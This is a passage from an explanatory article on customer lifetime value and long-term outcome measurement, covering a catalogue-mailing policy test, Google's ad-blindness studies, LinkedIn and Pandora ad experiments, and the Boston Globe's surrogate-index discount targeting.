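At the firm's request, the new policy used a monthly discount rate of 3%, at which a dollar of profit a year away counts for about 70 cents. Sun explains that the managers cared mainly about annual profit. Because time was short, the policy relied on the estimates from 100,000 customers.

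The results below are percentage differences between the new policy and the usual one, with the model's predictions in brackets. "Total" is the profit earned during the test plus the estimated value of the customers at its end.

| Customer group | Profit during the test | Estimated value at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | −96% (−56%) | +27% (+22%) | +7% (+11%) |
| Moderate value | 0% (−2%) | +14% (+7%) | +10% (+5%) |
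| High value | −26% (0%) | −15% (+5%) | −16% (+3%) |

Low-value customers received more catalogues than before, and the extra orders didn't cover the extra cost within six months. Profit from these customers fell by 96% over that period, but it was small to begin with. The percentages imply that six-month profit made up only about a sixth of their total. The moderate group did best because its customers ended in more valuable states without reducing current profit.

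The new policy failed with high-value customers. It mailed them less often, on the assumption that loyal customers would order anyway, and the lost sales exceeded the savings on catalogues. Simester and colleagues trace the error to a lack of data. The firm had mailed these customers more than 85% of the time, so the model had few examples of what happened when it didn't. Almost all of those examples came from nine of the 108 mailing dates used for estimation. Even fewer examples showed customers missing several catalogues in a row. If a firm withholds 15% of its catalogues at random, only about one customer in 300 misses three in a row.

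The one encouraging sign in this group came in the last four weeks, when the new policy sent 20% fewer catalogues and earned over 2% more gross profit, before mailing costs. But four weeks is a short period, and the researchers found this while re-examining a disappointing result.

The gains for the other two groups also need some caution. Neither group brought in more profit than its comparison group during the test itself, so the case for the new policy rests on the estimated values at the end, which came from the same model used to design the policy. The customers' new states reflect real orders, so the estimates have some basis in data, but Simester and colleagues had no data on what the customers spent afterwards. Sun's thesis, finished while the test was still running, found that the model's predictions had been too high over the first five mailings. Sun had no figures for the comparison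 group at that point and couldn't rule out a weak economy as the cause.

The model also assumes that customers in the same state behave the same way under any policy. But a customer who notices that catalogues arrive less often may start to expect fewer, and the mailing stock captures only part of that change. The firm was keen to use the new policy for its less valuable customers but kept the old one for its most valuable ones.

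### Predicting value and raising it

Much of the work on lifetime value predicts what each customer will do if the firm carries on as before, rather than choosing actions. The best-known model for firms whose customers have no contract is the Pareto/NBD, which Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo published in 1987. In this model, each customer buys at random times, at a steady average rate, until they stop for good at a moment the firm doesn't observe. Both the buying rate and the chance of stopping vary between customers.

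Fader, Hardie and Lee (2003), in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, proposed a simpler version, in which a customer can stop only immediately after a purchase. Its assumptions give a neat answer to the question of whether a silent customer has left. If someone buys at rate λ, stops after any purchase with probability p, and last bought a time s ago, then

P(still a customer) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p)) · e^(λs))

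If p = 0.1 and someone has bought nothing for four months, the probability that they are still a customer is only 14% if they normally buy every month, but 77% if they normally buy every four months. The firm doesn't know λ or p for any individual, so the model infers how both vary across all customers and uses each person's record to narrow down their values. From that record, it needs only the number of purchases and the date of the last one.

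The formula has no term for the firm's actions. The Marketing Science Institute's *Your CLV Model Is Blind to Marketing* (2026) likewise criticises most lifetime-value models for ignoring emails and promotions, which leads managers to treat value as a fixed trait of the customer. Such models can help a firm value its customer base, but not decide whom to send an offer to, because that depends on how much the offer would change each customer's value.

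Suppose the broadband company can send a retention offer that costs it 10 per customer.

| Customer | Value without the offer | Value with the offer | Gain after the cost of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 100 | 103 | −7 |
| Wavering | 40 | 65 | +15 |
| Nearly gone | 10 | 12 | −8 |

If the company sends the offer to the customer with the highest predicted value, it loses 7, because that loyal customer was staying anyway. If it sends the offer to the customer most likely to leave, it loses 8, because that customer leaves regardless. The offer earns more than it costs only when it goes to the wavering customer, and neither ranking puts that customer first. Some offers do harm, for instance by reminding a contented customer to compare prices.

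Eva Ascarza tested the second of these rankings in *Retention Futility*, a 2018 paper on customers at risk of leaving. According to the award statement by Grewal (2019), Ascarza used field data from a wireless provider and a membership organization to compare targeting by risk with targeting by "lift", the change an offer makes. In simulations on both data sets, targeting by lift kept more customers. Keeping more customers does not necessarily mean earning more. A study described by ECDA, the data analytics centre at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compared each customer's spending and length of stay with and without an offer, and used the difference to decide how many people to target. In two field experiments, this was significantly more profitable than the firms' existing methods.

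A firm can estimate the gain only by comparing similar customers whom it treated differently, and the catalogue firm had few such comparisons for its best customers because it had always mailed them. Those customers may have been valuable partly because of the mailings, and a model that predicts value from past orders can't estimate how much of that value would remain without them.

### Testing a policy on old records

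A firm would rather discover a failure like the one with high-value customers before it releases a policy. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), researchers at the software company Adobe, worked on this problem for website advertising in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. Advertisers normally count clicks per visit, which treats each visit as if it came from a new person. The researchers also counted clicks per visitor, which they called lifetime value, although it includes no purchases or profit.

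Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor can rank policies in opposite order. In an illustration from the paper, one policy pushes a final offer immediately. Half the visitors click and nobody returns, so it scores 0.5 on both measures. The other policy leads people towards the offer over several visits. Four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, which is 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. Choosing by clicks per visit alone would reject the second policy, even though it gets three times as many clicks from each person.

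The method for testing a policy on old records, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to visitors whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. It multiplies each visitor's clicks by

(π_new(ad₁) / π_old(ad₁)) × (π_new(ad₂) / π_old(ad₂)) × …

with one ratio per visit, each dividing the new policy's probability of showing that ad by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy chose at random among seven offers, and the new one shows its favourite 90% of the time. A visitor who happened to see the favourite has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ (1/7), or 6.3. If it happened on two visits, the weight is about 40.

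The estimate is right on average, but it gets noisier with every visit. Someone who saw the action the new policy takes most often on five visits in a row would have a weight of almost 10,000, and random choice produces such a visitor once in 16,807, so the estimate depends on a few people. Theocharous and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each click only by the visits up to that point. The method also fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take.

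Because of this noise, they judged a policy by a cautious lower bound and not by its average. One version of the bound is

bound = average − t · σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted results, n is the number of visitors, and t depends on how sure the firm wants to be. Say the new policy averages 0.05 clicks per visitor with σ = 1, and the current policy earns 0.04. With 10,000 visitors and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.034, so the firm should wait. With 40,000 visitors it is about 0.042, and the firm can go ahead. This version assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. The researchers also tried a stricter bound without that assumption, which needs more data to approve the same policy.

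The records came from two banks' websites. One data set had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the other had 12 offers and 4 million interactions. A small share of each site's visitors had seen offers chosen at random, which made the weighting possible. The short-sighted policy showed the offer with the best predicted chance of a click, while the farsighted one also counted predicted clicks on later visits, with γ = 0.9. On both data sets, the short-sighted policy had the better bound for clicks per visit and the farsighted policy had the better bound for clicks per visitor. The gain was estimated from logged data, without a live release, and only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, which left little room for long-term effects.

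The catalogue study used the other main approach, which builds a model of customers and calculates how a policy would perform in it. *AI and Personalization*, a review of the field, calls this the direct method. The review also lists a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model with importance weights. The direct method is less noisy than weighting, but any errors in the model carry over into its estimates. Neither the direct method nor weighting can make up for missing records of what happens when a firm doesn't contact its best customers.

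### Learned states and promotions

The catalogue researchers chose their 13 variables with the firm's help. Firms now hold far more detail on each customer, much of it irrelevant, and an algorithm that uses all of it can mistake noise for a pattern. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Personalization with Multiple Customer Signals*, train a model to compress this detail into a few numbers that serve as the customer's state. The model must use these numbers to predict several behaviours that drive long-term value, drawing on signals such as recency, engagement and spending, so that the numbers don't reflect only the next purchase. The catalogue researchers grouped customers by long-run profit for a similar reason.

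Ma and colleagues used data from a free mobile game that adjusts its difficulty to the player. They report 37% more spending of in-game currency over 30 days than with standard methods for learning from logged data, and 24% more than with other advanced ways of building states. Thirty days is short for a customer relationship, though, and spending can rise for reasons that players wouldn't welcome. *The Monetization Agent* (Chang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which players watch adverts in return for help, such as an easier level, so making the game harder can increase advertising revenue in the short term.

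For promotions, the strongest evidence from real customers comes from a coupon system for livestream shopping. Xiao Liu (2022) trained it on past data to account for shoppers who wait for a better coupon. In a large field experiment, it raised the platform's revenue by twice as much as policies that ignore how today's coupon affects later behaviour. Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit, since coupons cost money.

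In *Optimizing promotional campaigns to maximize customer lifetime value*, Mandania, Cadogan and colleagues (2025) instead have the system keep learning after release. As purchases come in, it updates its estimate of how well each promotion works for each group of customers. This suits a firm that doesn't know how much its customers spend with competitors, because the system can learn from customers' responses instead. The evidence comes from simulations of a ferry travel agency, so it depends on how well the simulated travellers match real ones.

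Continual learning can also get stuck. Sun examined what happens when a firm repeatedly collects data under its current policy, re-estimates its model and improves the policy. If the model's states group together customers with unobserved differences, the process can settle on a policy that is repeatedly confirmed by the data it generates. In one small example, this was true of three policies with very different profits. A ferry company that always sent discounts to its regular travellers would learn a lot about how they respond to discounts but not whether they would have sailed at full price. To find out, it would have to withhold the discount from some of them at random, as Simester and colleagues also recommended for the catalogue firm's best customers.

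## Google search ads: measuring how users respond months later

Like the catalogue firm, a search engine faces a repeated choice. At every search, it decides how many ads to show, and it earns money when someone clicks one. If the ads are irrelevant or lead to disappointing pages, people may learn to skip all ads, even good ones. Researchers call this *ads blindness*. The opposite is *ads sightedness*, where people become more willing to click after good experiences.

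Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked in Google's search ads group, found a way to measure both. They published their results in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) and explained the methods for a wider audience in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

### How extra ads can lose money

The 2015 paper breaks ad revenue into six factors, in an equation that the writer Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, reproduces:

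revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

More ads per search can raise revenue on the first day. Blindness then lowers clicks per ad over the following weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked this for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the data reasonably well. One can write such a curve as

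U(t) = L · (1 − e^(−kt))

where U(t) is the learned change in clicks per ad after t days, L is the eventual change, and k is the learning rate.

The numbers in this example are invented. A search engine handles a million searches a day with two ads each. People click 5% of the ads and each click earns $1, so daily revenue is $100,000. The company raises the load to 2.5 ads per search. The added ads are less relevant, so the click rate immediately drops to 4.4%, but revenue still rises to $110,000. Users then gradually become 15% less willing to click (L = −15%, k = 1/40 per day).

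| Day | Learned change in clicks per ad | Daily revenue | Compared with the old ad load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $110,000 | +10.0% |
| 14 | −4.4% | $105,100 | +5.1% |
| 30 | −7.9% | $101,300 | +1.3% |
| 90 | −13.4% | $95,200 | −4.8% |
| Eventually | −15.0% | $93,500 | −6.5% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 7.4%. Daily revenue drops below its old level after day 37, but total revenue since the start stays ahead until about day 91. A company that looked only at the total would therefore see no loss even in a three-month test.

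### Why a longer test is not enough

Companies usually evaluate a change with an *A/B test*, in which a random group of users gets the new version and a control group keeps the old one. A longer test gives users time to develop ad blindness, but the difference between the groups still combines the immediate effect of the ads with the learned response. In the example, suppose day 90 falls just before Christmas, when shoppers welcome ads, and the extra ads bring an immediate gain of 16% instead of 10%. Revenue is then 1.16 × 0.866, or about 100% of the control group's, so the test shows almost no change even though users have become 13% less willing to click.

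Random assignment cancels anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in December searches, but it doesn't cancel a change in how much difference the extra ads make. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model, because many things could alter the immediate effect and it was hard to predict which would. The learned response was also small enough that the estimate would have depended heavily on the model's assumptions.

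### Same ads, different histories

The researchers solved this by comparing people who were seeing the same ads but had seen different ones in the past. The simpler design adds a *post-period* to the end of the A/B test, during which both groups get identical ads. Any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. In the example, both groups would go back to two ads per search. The control group would click 5% of them, and the group that had spent 90 days with the extra ads would click about 4.3%. The researchers also compared the groups before the test, when both got identical ads, to check that they were alike.

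Post-period measurements were reliable and repeatable, but only after months of treatment. They are also taken while users are readjusting, since ad blindness presumably starts to fade once the normal ads return.

The other design tracks users' learning day by day. One group sees the extra ads throughout. Each day, the experimenters also draw a fresh random group from a large pool of users who normally see the old ad load, show them the extra ads for that day only, and compare the two groups. On day 90 of the example, the fresh group clicks 4.4% of the ads and the long-exposed group 3.8%. Christmas affects both groups in the same way, so the relative gap of 13.4% measures what the long-exposed group has learned.

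Google identified users by *cookies*, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on later visits. The researchers compared cookies that kept a fixed assignment with cookies that they reassigned daily, and called this a cookie cookie-day comparison.

At Microsoft, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, proposed a method that needs only an ordinary A/B test:

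learned change = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

Here T and C are the average results of the treatment and control groups, in the first period and in period t. The formula treats any widening of the gap between the groups as learning, so a Christmas effect like the one above would distort it. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that distortions large enough to matter are rare. In a 14-day simulation with a true learning rate of 0.333, their method gave 0.339 on average, with a standard error of 0.052. Their version of Google's design gave 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107. The error was so large because the design split the users into 14 groups. Google could draw on a large pool of users every day, but a firm with fewer users may have to accept Microsoft's assumption that any widening of the gap comes from learning.

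### A long-term score from short tests

Google could not run a study of about three months for every proposed change. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore used their finished studies to build a model that predicts the learned response from measurements available in a short test. The best predictors were measures of the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

Each study supplied only one data point, so the model could easily fit chance patterns. The usual safeguard is to fit a model on some of the data and test it on the rest. But several studies had tested similar changes, and splitting these between the two sets would have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers kept similar studies in the same set and preferred simple models that people could interpret. The model covered changes to ad load and ranking, but not to the user interface, whose effects were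 much harder to predict.

With such a prediction, a company can estimate the eventual result within days. In the invented example, the short test shows a 10% gain and the model predicts a 15% fall in clicks per ad, so predicted long-run revenue is 93.5% of the old level (1.10 × 0.85). Google used a score of this kind to judge experiments. Like RUDDER's redistributed reward, the score lets even a short-sighted system account for a later loss. Google predicted the behaviour of the average user, whereas the *Boston Globe* had to predict late outcomes for individual subscribers.

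In 2011, Google also changed the rule its ad auction uses to decide which ads appear and in what order. The new rule accounted for the long-term effect of showing each ad and gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. An advertiser with a high bid but a disappointing page would presumably have ranked lower than before.

Cai, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, later worked out what the best auction of this kind would look like. Their model describes a user by one number, c, the current probability of clicking. Each ad shown can raise or lower c for the next search. When there is room for one ad, the auction that earns the most discounted revenue gives each ad the score

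c · φ + γ · (V after this ad − V after no ad)

and shows the ad with the highest score, or none if every score is negative. Here φ is the advertiser's bid, adjusted for how much the auction can expect to collect, and V is the expected future revenue from the user. Suppose c is 0.1, and a misleading ad with φ = $1.00 lowers discounted future revenue by 3 cents, while a useful one with φ = $0.80 raises it by 1 cent. The misleading ad scores 7 cents and the useful one 9, so the useful ad wins despite earning less today. An ad that brings in nothing now can even be worth showing if it makes later clicks more likely. The model assumes that the company knows or can estimate how each ad changes c, which is exactly what took Google months to measure.

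### Half the ads on mobile phones

Google found strong learned effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. It introduced one of these reductions in ten weekly steps, each covering another 10% of traffic, and kept a comparison group on the old ad load. Clicks per ad rose immediately for each new group and then kept climbing. On any given day, groups that had switched earlier clicked more than those that had just switched, which is the same kind of evidence as the cookie cookie-day comparison.

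Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report that the reduction benefited both users and the business, but in the passage Gwern quotes, they base the revenue claim on an estimate that the long-term change would be positive. Gwern points out that if only clicks per ad had changed, that rate would have had to double to make up for halving the number of ads, while the published curves rise by at most 20%. Gwern infers that people must also have searched more, perhaps by 50–70%. That figure is speculative because the curves come from one reduction out of several, and the calculation assumes that the price per click stayed the same, although advertisers competing for fewer places might well have paid more.

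### LinkedIn's smaller effect

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, applied Google's design to LinkedIn's mobile feed, which normally left at least six items between ads. They tested gaps from three to nine, keeping about a million members on each setting for around three months. A comparison group of some 50 million other members usually saw the normal gap, with a 0.42% chance of seeing a different one.

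Showing more ads on LinkedIn raised revenue and lowered clicks per ad, both at first and later. The part of the effect that came from users learning was statistically significant but much smaller than the immediate effect, so a short test would have estimated the effect on revenue roughly correctly. One likely reason is that LinkedIn changed only the number of ads and kept their quality constant, whereas the learned effects at Google depended on ad quality.

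The LinkedIn result may be the more typical one. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms. The specialists largely agreed that it is rare for a change to help in the short run but harm in the long run, or the reverse. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments.

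Three months may also have been too short. Most of LinkedIn's learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them, and the least active members changed the most. The number of different people interacting with the feed changed over time, but the total number of interactions showed no measurable long-term change because frequent visitors account for most of them.

### People who leave

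Clicks per ad can also hide departures. Suppose half of a service's users click 6% of ads and the other half click 2%, for an average of 4%. If a fifth of the second group leave because of the ads, the average rises to about 4.2%. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, simulated a streaming service in which extra ads raised clicks among active users at first but made almost no difference in the long run. Total expected clicks over each user's remaining lifetime still fell, because more people left. The researchers built those departures into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

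The music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that listeners were three times as sensitive to extra ads as a one-month test would have suggested. An earlier version of the study, which Gwern quotes, attributes about 41% of the lost listening in the final month to people who no longer used Pandora at all. More ads also led more listeners to pay for the ad-free version, so Pandora gained some subscription revenue.

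Google's researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or the number of tasks each user brought to the search engine. They suspected this was because their experiments kept quality high, and noted that tests on other sites had shown effects on overall use. In a contrasting case cited by Sigerson and colleagues, Microsoft deliberately made its Bing search results less relevant, and people put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often.

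Cookies make it hard to count how many users leave. Someone who deletes a cookie appears to have left, and on their next visit they look like a new user, who may land in a different test group. A person with a phone and a laptop counts as two users and may see a different ad load on each. Sadeghi and colleagues note that analysing only cookies assigned at the start of the test reduces the problem of deleted cookies, but over-represents people who rarely clear their browsers. Hohnhold and colleagues doubted that such biases explained their results, because cookie problems wouldn't consistently make people click more after seeing good ads and less after seeing bad ones. LinkedIn avoided part of the problem by using member accounts, but it changed the ads only in its mobile app, so members who also used a computer still saw the usual ads there.

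Clicks are also an imperfect measure of trust, even when a company counts every user correctly. When Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened a different mail program, clicks on the button rose by 28%. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were confused and kept clicking, hoping to reach their email. The increase faded within days, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users.

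## Boston Globe subscriptions: predicting long-term revenue from early behaviour

The *Boston Globe* had to decide which of its digital subscribers should get a discount. It had lowered its introductory price to attract new subscribers, who might cancel once they had to pay full price. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Dean Eckles, Jeremy Yang* (2020) gives this as the reason the newspaper needed help. Yang, Eckles and two colleagues ran two field experiments on the newspaper's subscribers and described them in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020).

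The main offer cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. For a subscriber who would have stayed anyway, this costs the newspaper $15.52. The newspaper recovers that amount if the discount makes someone stay a little over two weeks longer at full price. The discount mostly loses money during the eight weeks, so a policy trained on revenue from that period would hardly ever offer it. The newspaper cared about revenue over three years, but waiting three years for each result would have meant running several more campaigns before learning anything.

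### Predicting revenue from early behaviour

Yang and colleagues filled in the missing three-year revenue with a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the late outcome from several early ones:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is three-year revenue, S is what a subscriber does in the months after the offer, and X is what the newspaper knew about that person beforehand. The expectation is estimated from past subscribers whose later revenue is already known. Lifetime-value models can work without such data because they use a formula to project future revenue.

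For S, the researchers used six months of revenue and the number of articles read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. Revenue shows who has cancelled or received another discount. Reading indicates what people get from their subscription, particularly if they read things that are hard to find elsewhere, such as local sports coverage. X included postcodes, complaints, credit card expiry dates and earlier reading.

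Suppose that past subscribers who were still paying and reading after six months brought in $900 over three years. Those who were paying but had stopped reading brought in $500, and those who had cancelled brought in $100. Without a discount, new subscribers split 60%, 20% and 20% between these groups, so the index averages $660. With the discount, the split is 66%, 20% and 14%, so the index averages $708. After subtracting the discount's $16 cost, the predicted gain is $32 per subscriber, and the newspaper can calculate this after six months.

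### Three assumptions

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions under which the effect on the index equals the effect on the late outcome.

The first is random assignment. Who gets the offer may depend only on known traits and chance, and everyone must have some chance of getting it and of not getting it. An experiment can guarantee this.

The second condition, *surrogacy*, requires the offer to affect later revenue only through the early measures. Among subscribers with the same traits and the same first six months, having had the discount must make no difference to later revenue.

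The third, *comparability*, requires people with given traits and early behaviour to go on to spend as much as similar people did in the past. Yang and colleagues describe how an offer could break this condition. If only devoted subscribers used to read a certain section, reading it predicts loyalty, but an offer that leads casual readers to read it too would weaken that link.

No one can test the second and third conditions until the late outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues therefore checked the method on a Californian job-training programme, using nine years of records from four places. They set aside the later outcomes from Riverside and built an index from the other three places. Using six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments, they closely estimated the programme's nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real outcomes.

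### A discount that misleads the index

The index can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In this invented example, many subscribers cancel early unless they get a discount, so offering one raises revenue in the first six months. But the discount also gets people used to the lower price. The extra subscribers it retained all cancel at the end of month six, and the others are worth $500 each from then on instead of $600.

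| | No discount | Discount, as the index predicts | Discount, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per subscriber, months 1–6 | $135 | $150 | $150 |
| Share still subscribing after month 6, before the late cancellations | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Later revenue per person in that share | $600 | $600 | $389 |
| Three-year revenue per subscriber | $555 | $690 | $500 |

The index predicts a gain of $135, but the newspaper loses $55. Surrogacy fails because the discount changes what people consider a fair price, and that change doesn't show up in their payments or reading in the first six months. A survey question about the price might have detected it. Athey and colleagues likewise recommend combining several early measures. In their example, clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, so an index based only on clicks overrates clickbait. Adding the time people spend on the advertiser's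 website reduces the error.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can fail even when the whole long-term effect passes through the early measures, if something unobserved influences both early and late behaviour. For example, people with plenty of free time may read more and also keep their subscriptions longer, so the index treats reading as a cause of loyalty. If the newspaper then sends reminders that get busy people to open more articles, the index rises although those people are no more likely to stay, and some may even cancel because the reminders annoy them.

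This worry has some support from practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that in Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The specialists they consulted preferred to learn an index from past experiments, which show how late outcomes change when a company deliberately changes early ones. Few companies have run enough long experiments to do this.

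### From predictions to a targeting policy

Once the experiment has an imputed three-year revenue for every subscriber, the remaining task is to learn who should get the discount. Nobody both receives the offer and goes without it, so the researchers had to estimate the missing half of each comparison. They fitted a second model, m, which predicts the index from a subscriber's traits and the action taken. They then calculated a *doubly robust* score for each action a:

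score(a) = m(x, a) + (index − m(x, a)) / p(a | x)

The second term applies only to the action the subscriber received, and p is the probability of receiving that action. For the other action, the score is just the model's prediction.

Suppose the model m predicts $600 with the discount and $580 without it, and subscribers of this type had a 10% chance of getting it. One subscriber who got the discount has an index of $620. The discount's score for this subscriber is 600 + 20/0.1, or $800, and the score for no discount stays at $580. Dividing by 0.1 makes this person also count for nine similar subscribers who didn't get the offer. Individual scores vary widely, but their average over many subscribers is accurate if either the model or the probabilities are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. In an experiment, the researchers know the probabilities because they set them.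 The correction only moves the estimate towards the index, so it can't fix errors in the index itself.

The last step is to train a classifier, a program that uses subscribers' traits to determine who should get the offer. Training penalizes each mistake by the difference between the two scores, so a $100 error counts ten times as much as a $10 error.

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy based on the index is the best available if the index gets the sign of each effect right, even if it gets the size wrong. If it predicts that a discount will gain $60 and the true gain is $10, the discount is still the right choice. Errors lead to the wrong choice only when they turn a loss into an apparent gain, or the reverse. That is a real risk with discounts, because giving one to a subscriber who would have stayed loses only about $16, and a modest error in a three-year prediction can hide a loss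 that small.

### The two experiments

The first experiment began in August 2018 and covered about 45,000 digital subscribers. The researchers expected the discount to help mainly people who were likely to leave, so they gave those people a higher chance of receiving it, up to 50%. In all, the newspaper automatically applied the discount for 806 subscribers.

The discount made recipients less likely to cancel, but its average effect on revenue was still mostly negative after 18 months. Any profit therefore had to come from choosing recipients better. The learned policy would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. According to the index, this would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total, compared with offering no discount.

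The $40 is an average over everyone, including the 79% who would get no offer. The gain per person who would get one works out to about $190, or 27 weeks at full price. That is a lot to expect from a $16 discount, and the estimate is based on few people. More than 80% of subscribers had less than a 2% chance of getting the discount, so each of them who did get it stands in for at least 50 others.

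The policy favoured recent subscribers and people who read a moderate number of sports articles. It also chose many of the subscribers most likely to cancel, but it chose some of those least likely to cancel even more often. Ranking subscribers only by their risk of cancelling, which Ascarza had already criticised, would have missed these low-risk subscribers.

The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers. None of those who got an offer this time had received the first discount. The experiment tested six offers:

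- a thank-you email
- a $20 gift card
- a price of $5.99 a week for four weeks
- a price of $5.99 a week for eight weeks
- a price of $4.99 a week for eight weeks, as before
- a price of $3.99 a week for eight weeks

The policy from the first experiment determined who was likely to get an offer. To keep some randomness, the researchers randomly resampled the first experiment's data many times and learned a policy from each sample. If 30% of these policies would give a subscriber an offer, that subscriber had a 30% chance of getting one. This procedure selected 5,688 people, each of whom got one of the six offers at random.

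The two smallest discounts reduced cancellations the most, which surprised the researchers. Offering four weeks at $5.99 to someone who would have stayed anyway costs the newspaper less than $4. The policy that was learned from these results gives 27% of subscribers that offer, 25% the eight-week version, 25% only the email and 23% nothing. Each of the other options goes to fewer than 1%, including the discount that the first policy would have given to a fifth of subscribers. The estimated gain over three years was $30 per subscriber (interval $12 to $50), or $2.8 million in total.

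The two totals add up to the paper's headline figure of $4–5 million. This is a projection, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the revenue impact of their approach. Each total estimates what a policy would have earned if the newspaper had applied it to all the subscribers in that experiment, and most of the three-year revenue used in the estimate comes from the index's predictions. Boston Globe Media helped to fund the research.

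### Comparison with real revenue

By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of real revenue data from the first experiment. They used it to compare three kinds of policy: those learned from the index, from the real 18-month revenue, and from early revenue alone.

| Policy learned from | Result over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Index based on the first month | No detectable gain over offering nothing |
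| Index based on the first two to six months | Significantly better than offering nothing |
| Revenue in the first one to six months, without an index | No detectable gain over offering nothing |
| Real 18-month revenue | $8 per subscriber better than the six-month index (interval from $5 worse to $24 better) |

One month was too short because the discount was still running, so subscribers had not yet reacted to the return of the full price. The failure of early revenue is the clearest evidence for the index. It also seems to conflict with the experience of the specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted, who found that few measures predicted a long-run outcome better than the same outcome measured early. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a discount is harder to judge this way because it cuts revenue at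 first and can only earn the money back later. The specialists also listed revenue as a possible exception on platforms where it conflicts with engagement in the short run.

The comparison with real revenue is less conclusive. The policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so any difference between them came from the other 28%. Sigerson and colleagues note that the test had low statistical power. The data are consistent with a true loss of $20 per subscriber, which would be substantial relative to the estimated three-year gain of $40. The comparison also covered only half of the three years the newspaper cared about.

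### When real outcomes are harder to learn from

The comparison treats the policy learned from real revenue as the standard to match. Huang and Ascarza (2024) argue in *Doing More with Less* that real long-term outcomes can be the worse training data, even for a firm that has waited long enough to collect them. This happens mainly when the outcome is a sum of repeated actions, such as purchases. Over time, customers' spending diverges for reasons that are unrelated to the offer and that their recorded traits don't explain, such as having a baby, moving house or finding a cheaper shop. Each month adds more of this variation, while the offer's effect may have ended long before.

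Suppose an offer raises a customer's spending by $5 a month for six months and then stops working. Suppose also that unexplained differences between customers have a standard deviation of $20 a month. The table gives the number of customers a firm needs in each group for the effect to be twice its standard error.

| Months of spending counted | Total effect of the offer | Customers needed, if the differences are new each month | Customers needed, if each customer's difference persists |
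|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $30 | 21 | 128 |
| 12 | $30 | 43 | 512 |
| 36 | $30 | 128 | 4,608 |

A firm that waits three years instead of six months needs between 6 and 36 times as many customers to detect the same effect. The random apples in the key-and-door game made the key's value hard to detect in the same way. If the offer kept working for all 36 months, its total effect would be $180 and 128 customers would again be enough in the last column, so long-term outcomes are a poor guide mainly when effects fade.

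Learning a targeting policy takes even more data than this, because it requires estimating which customers respond more than others. With too little data, the model fits coincidences. If a few customers in one town got the offer and later happened to spend a lot, the model predicts that people in that town respond well and sends them more offers.

The index removes much of this noise by replacing each customer's actual spending with the average for past customers who began in the same way, so a house move in the second year no longer matters. Athey and colleagues prove that an effect estimated from the index is less noisy than one estimated from the real outcome, provided their assumptions hold and the past data are plentiful. In the *Globe* data, the index also gives narrower confidence intervals. But narrow intervals can mislead, because they leave out any error from assumptions that don't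 hold.

Huang and Ascarza refine this approach for firms without contracts, where a customer who buys little may have left or may just buy rarely. They use one model to predict when a customer will make their last purchase and another to predict how often they will buy until then. If an offer keeps customers longer but doesn't make them buy more often, it affects only the first prediction.

In simulations and a real-world application, policies learned from early signals did significantly better on long-term results than policies learned from the long-term outcome, and the two-model version beat existing ways of building the index. At the *Globe*, by contrast, the policy learned from real revenue did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Subscription revenue may be less noisy than shopping revenue. A subscriber pays a fixed price until cancelling, so revenue varies mainly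 with the cancellation date.

### Optimizing the index itself

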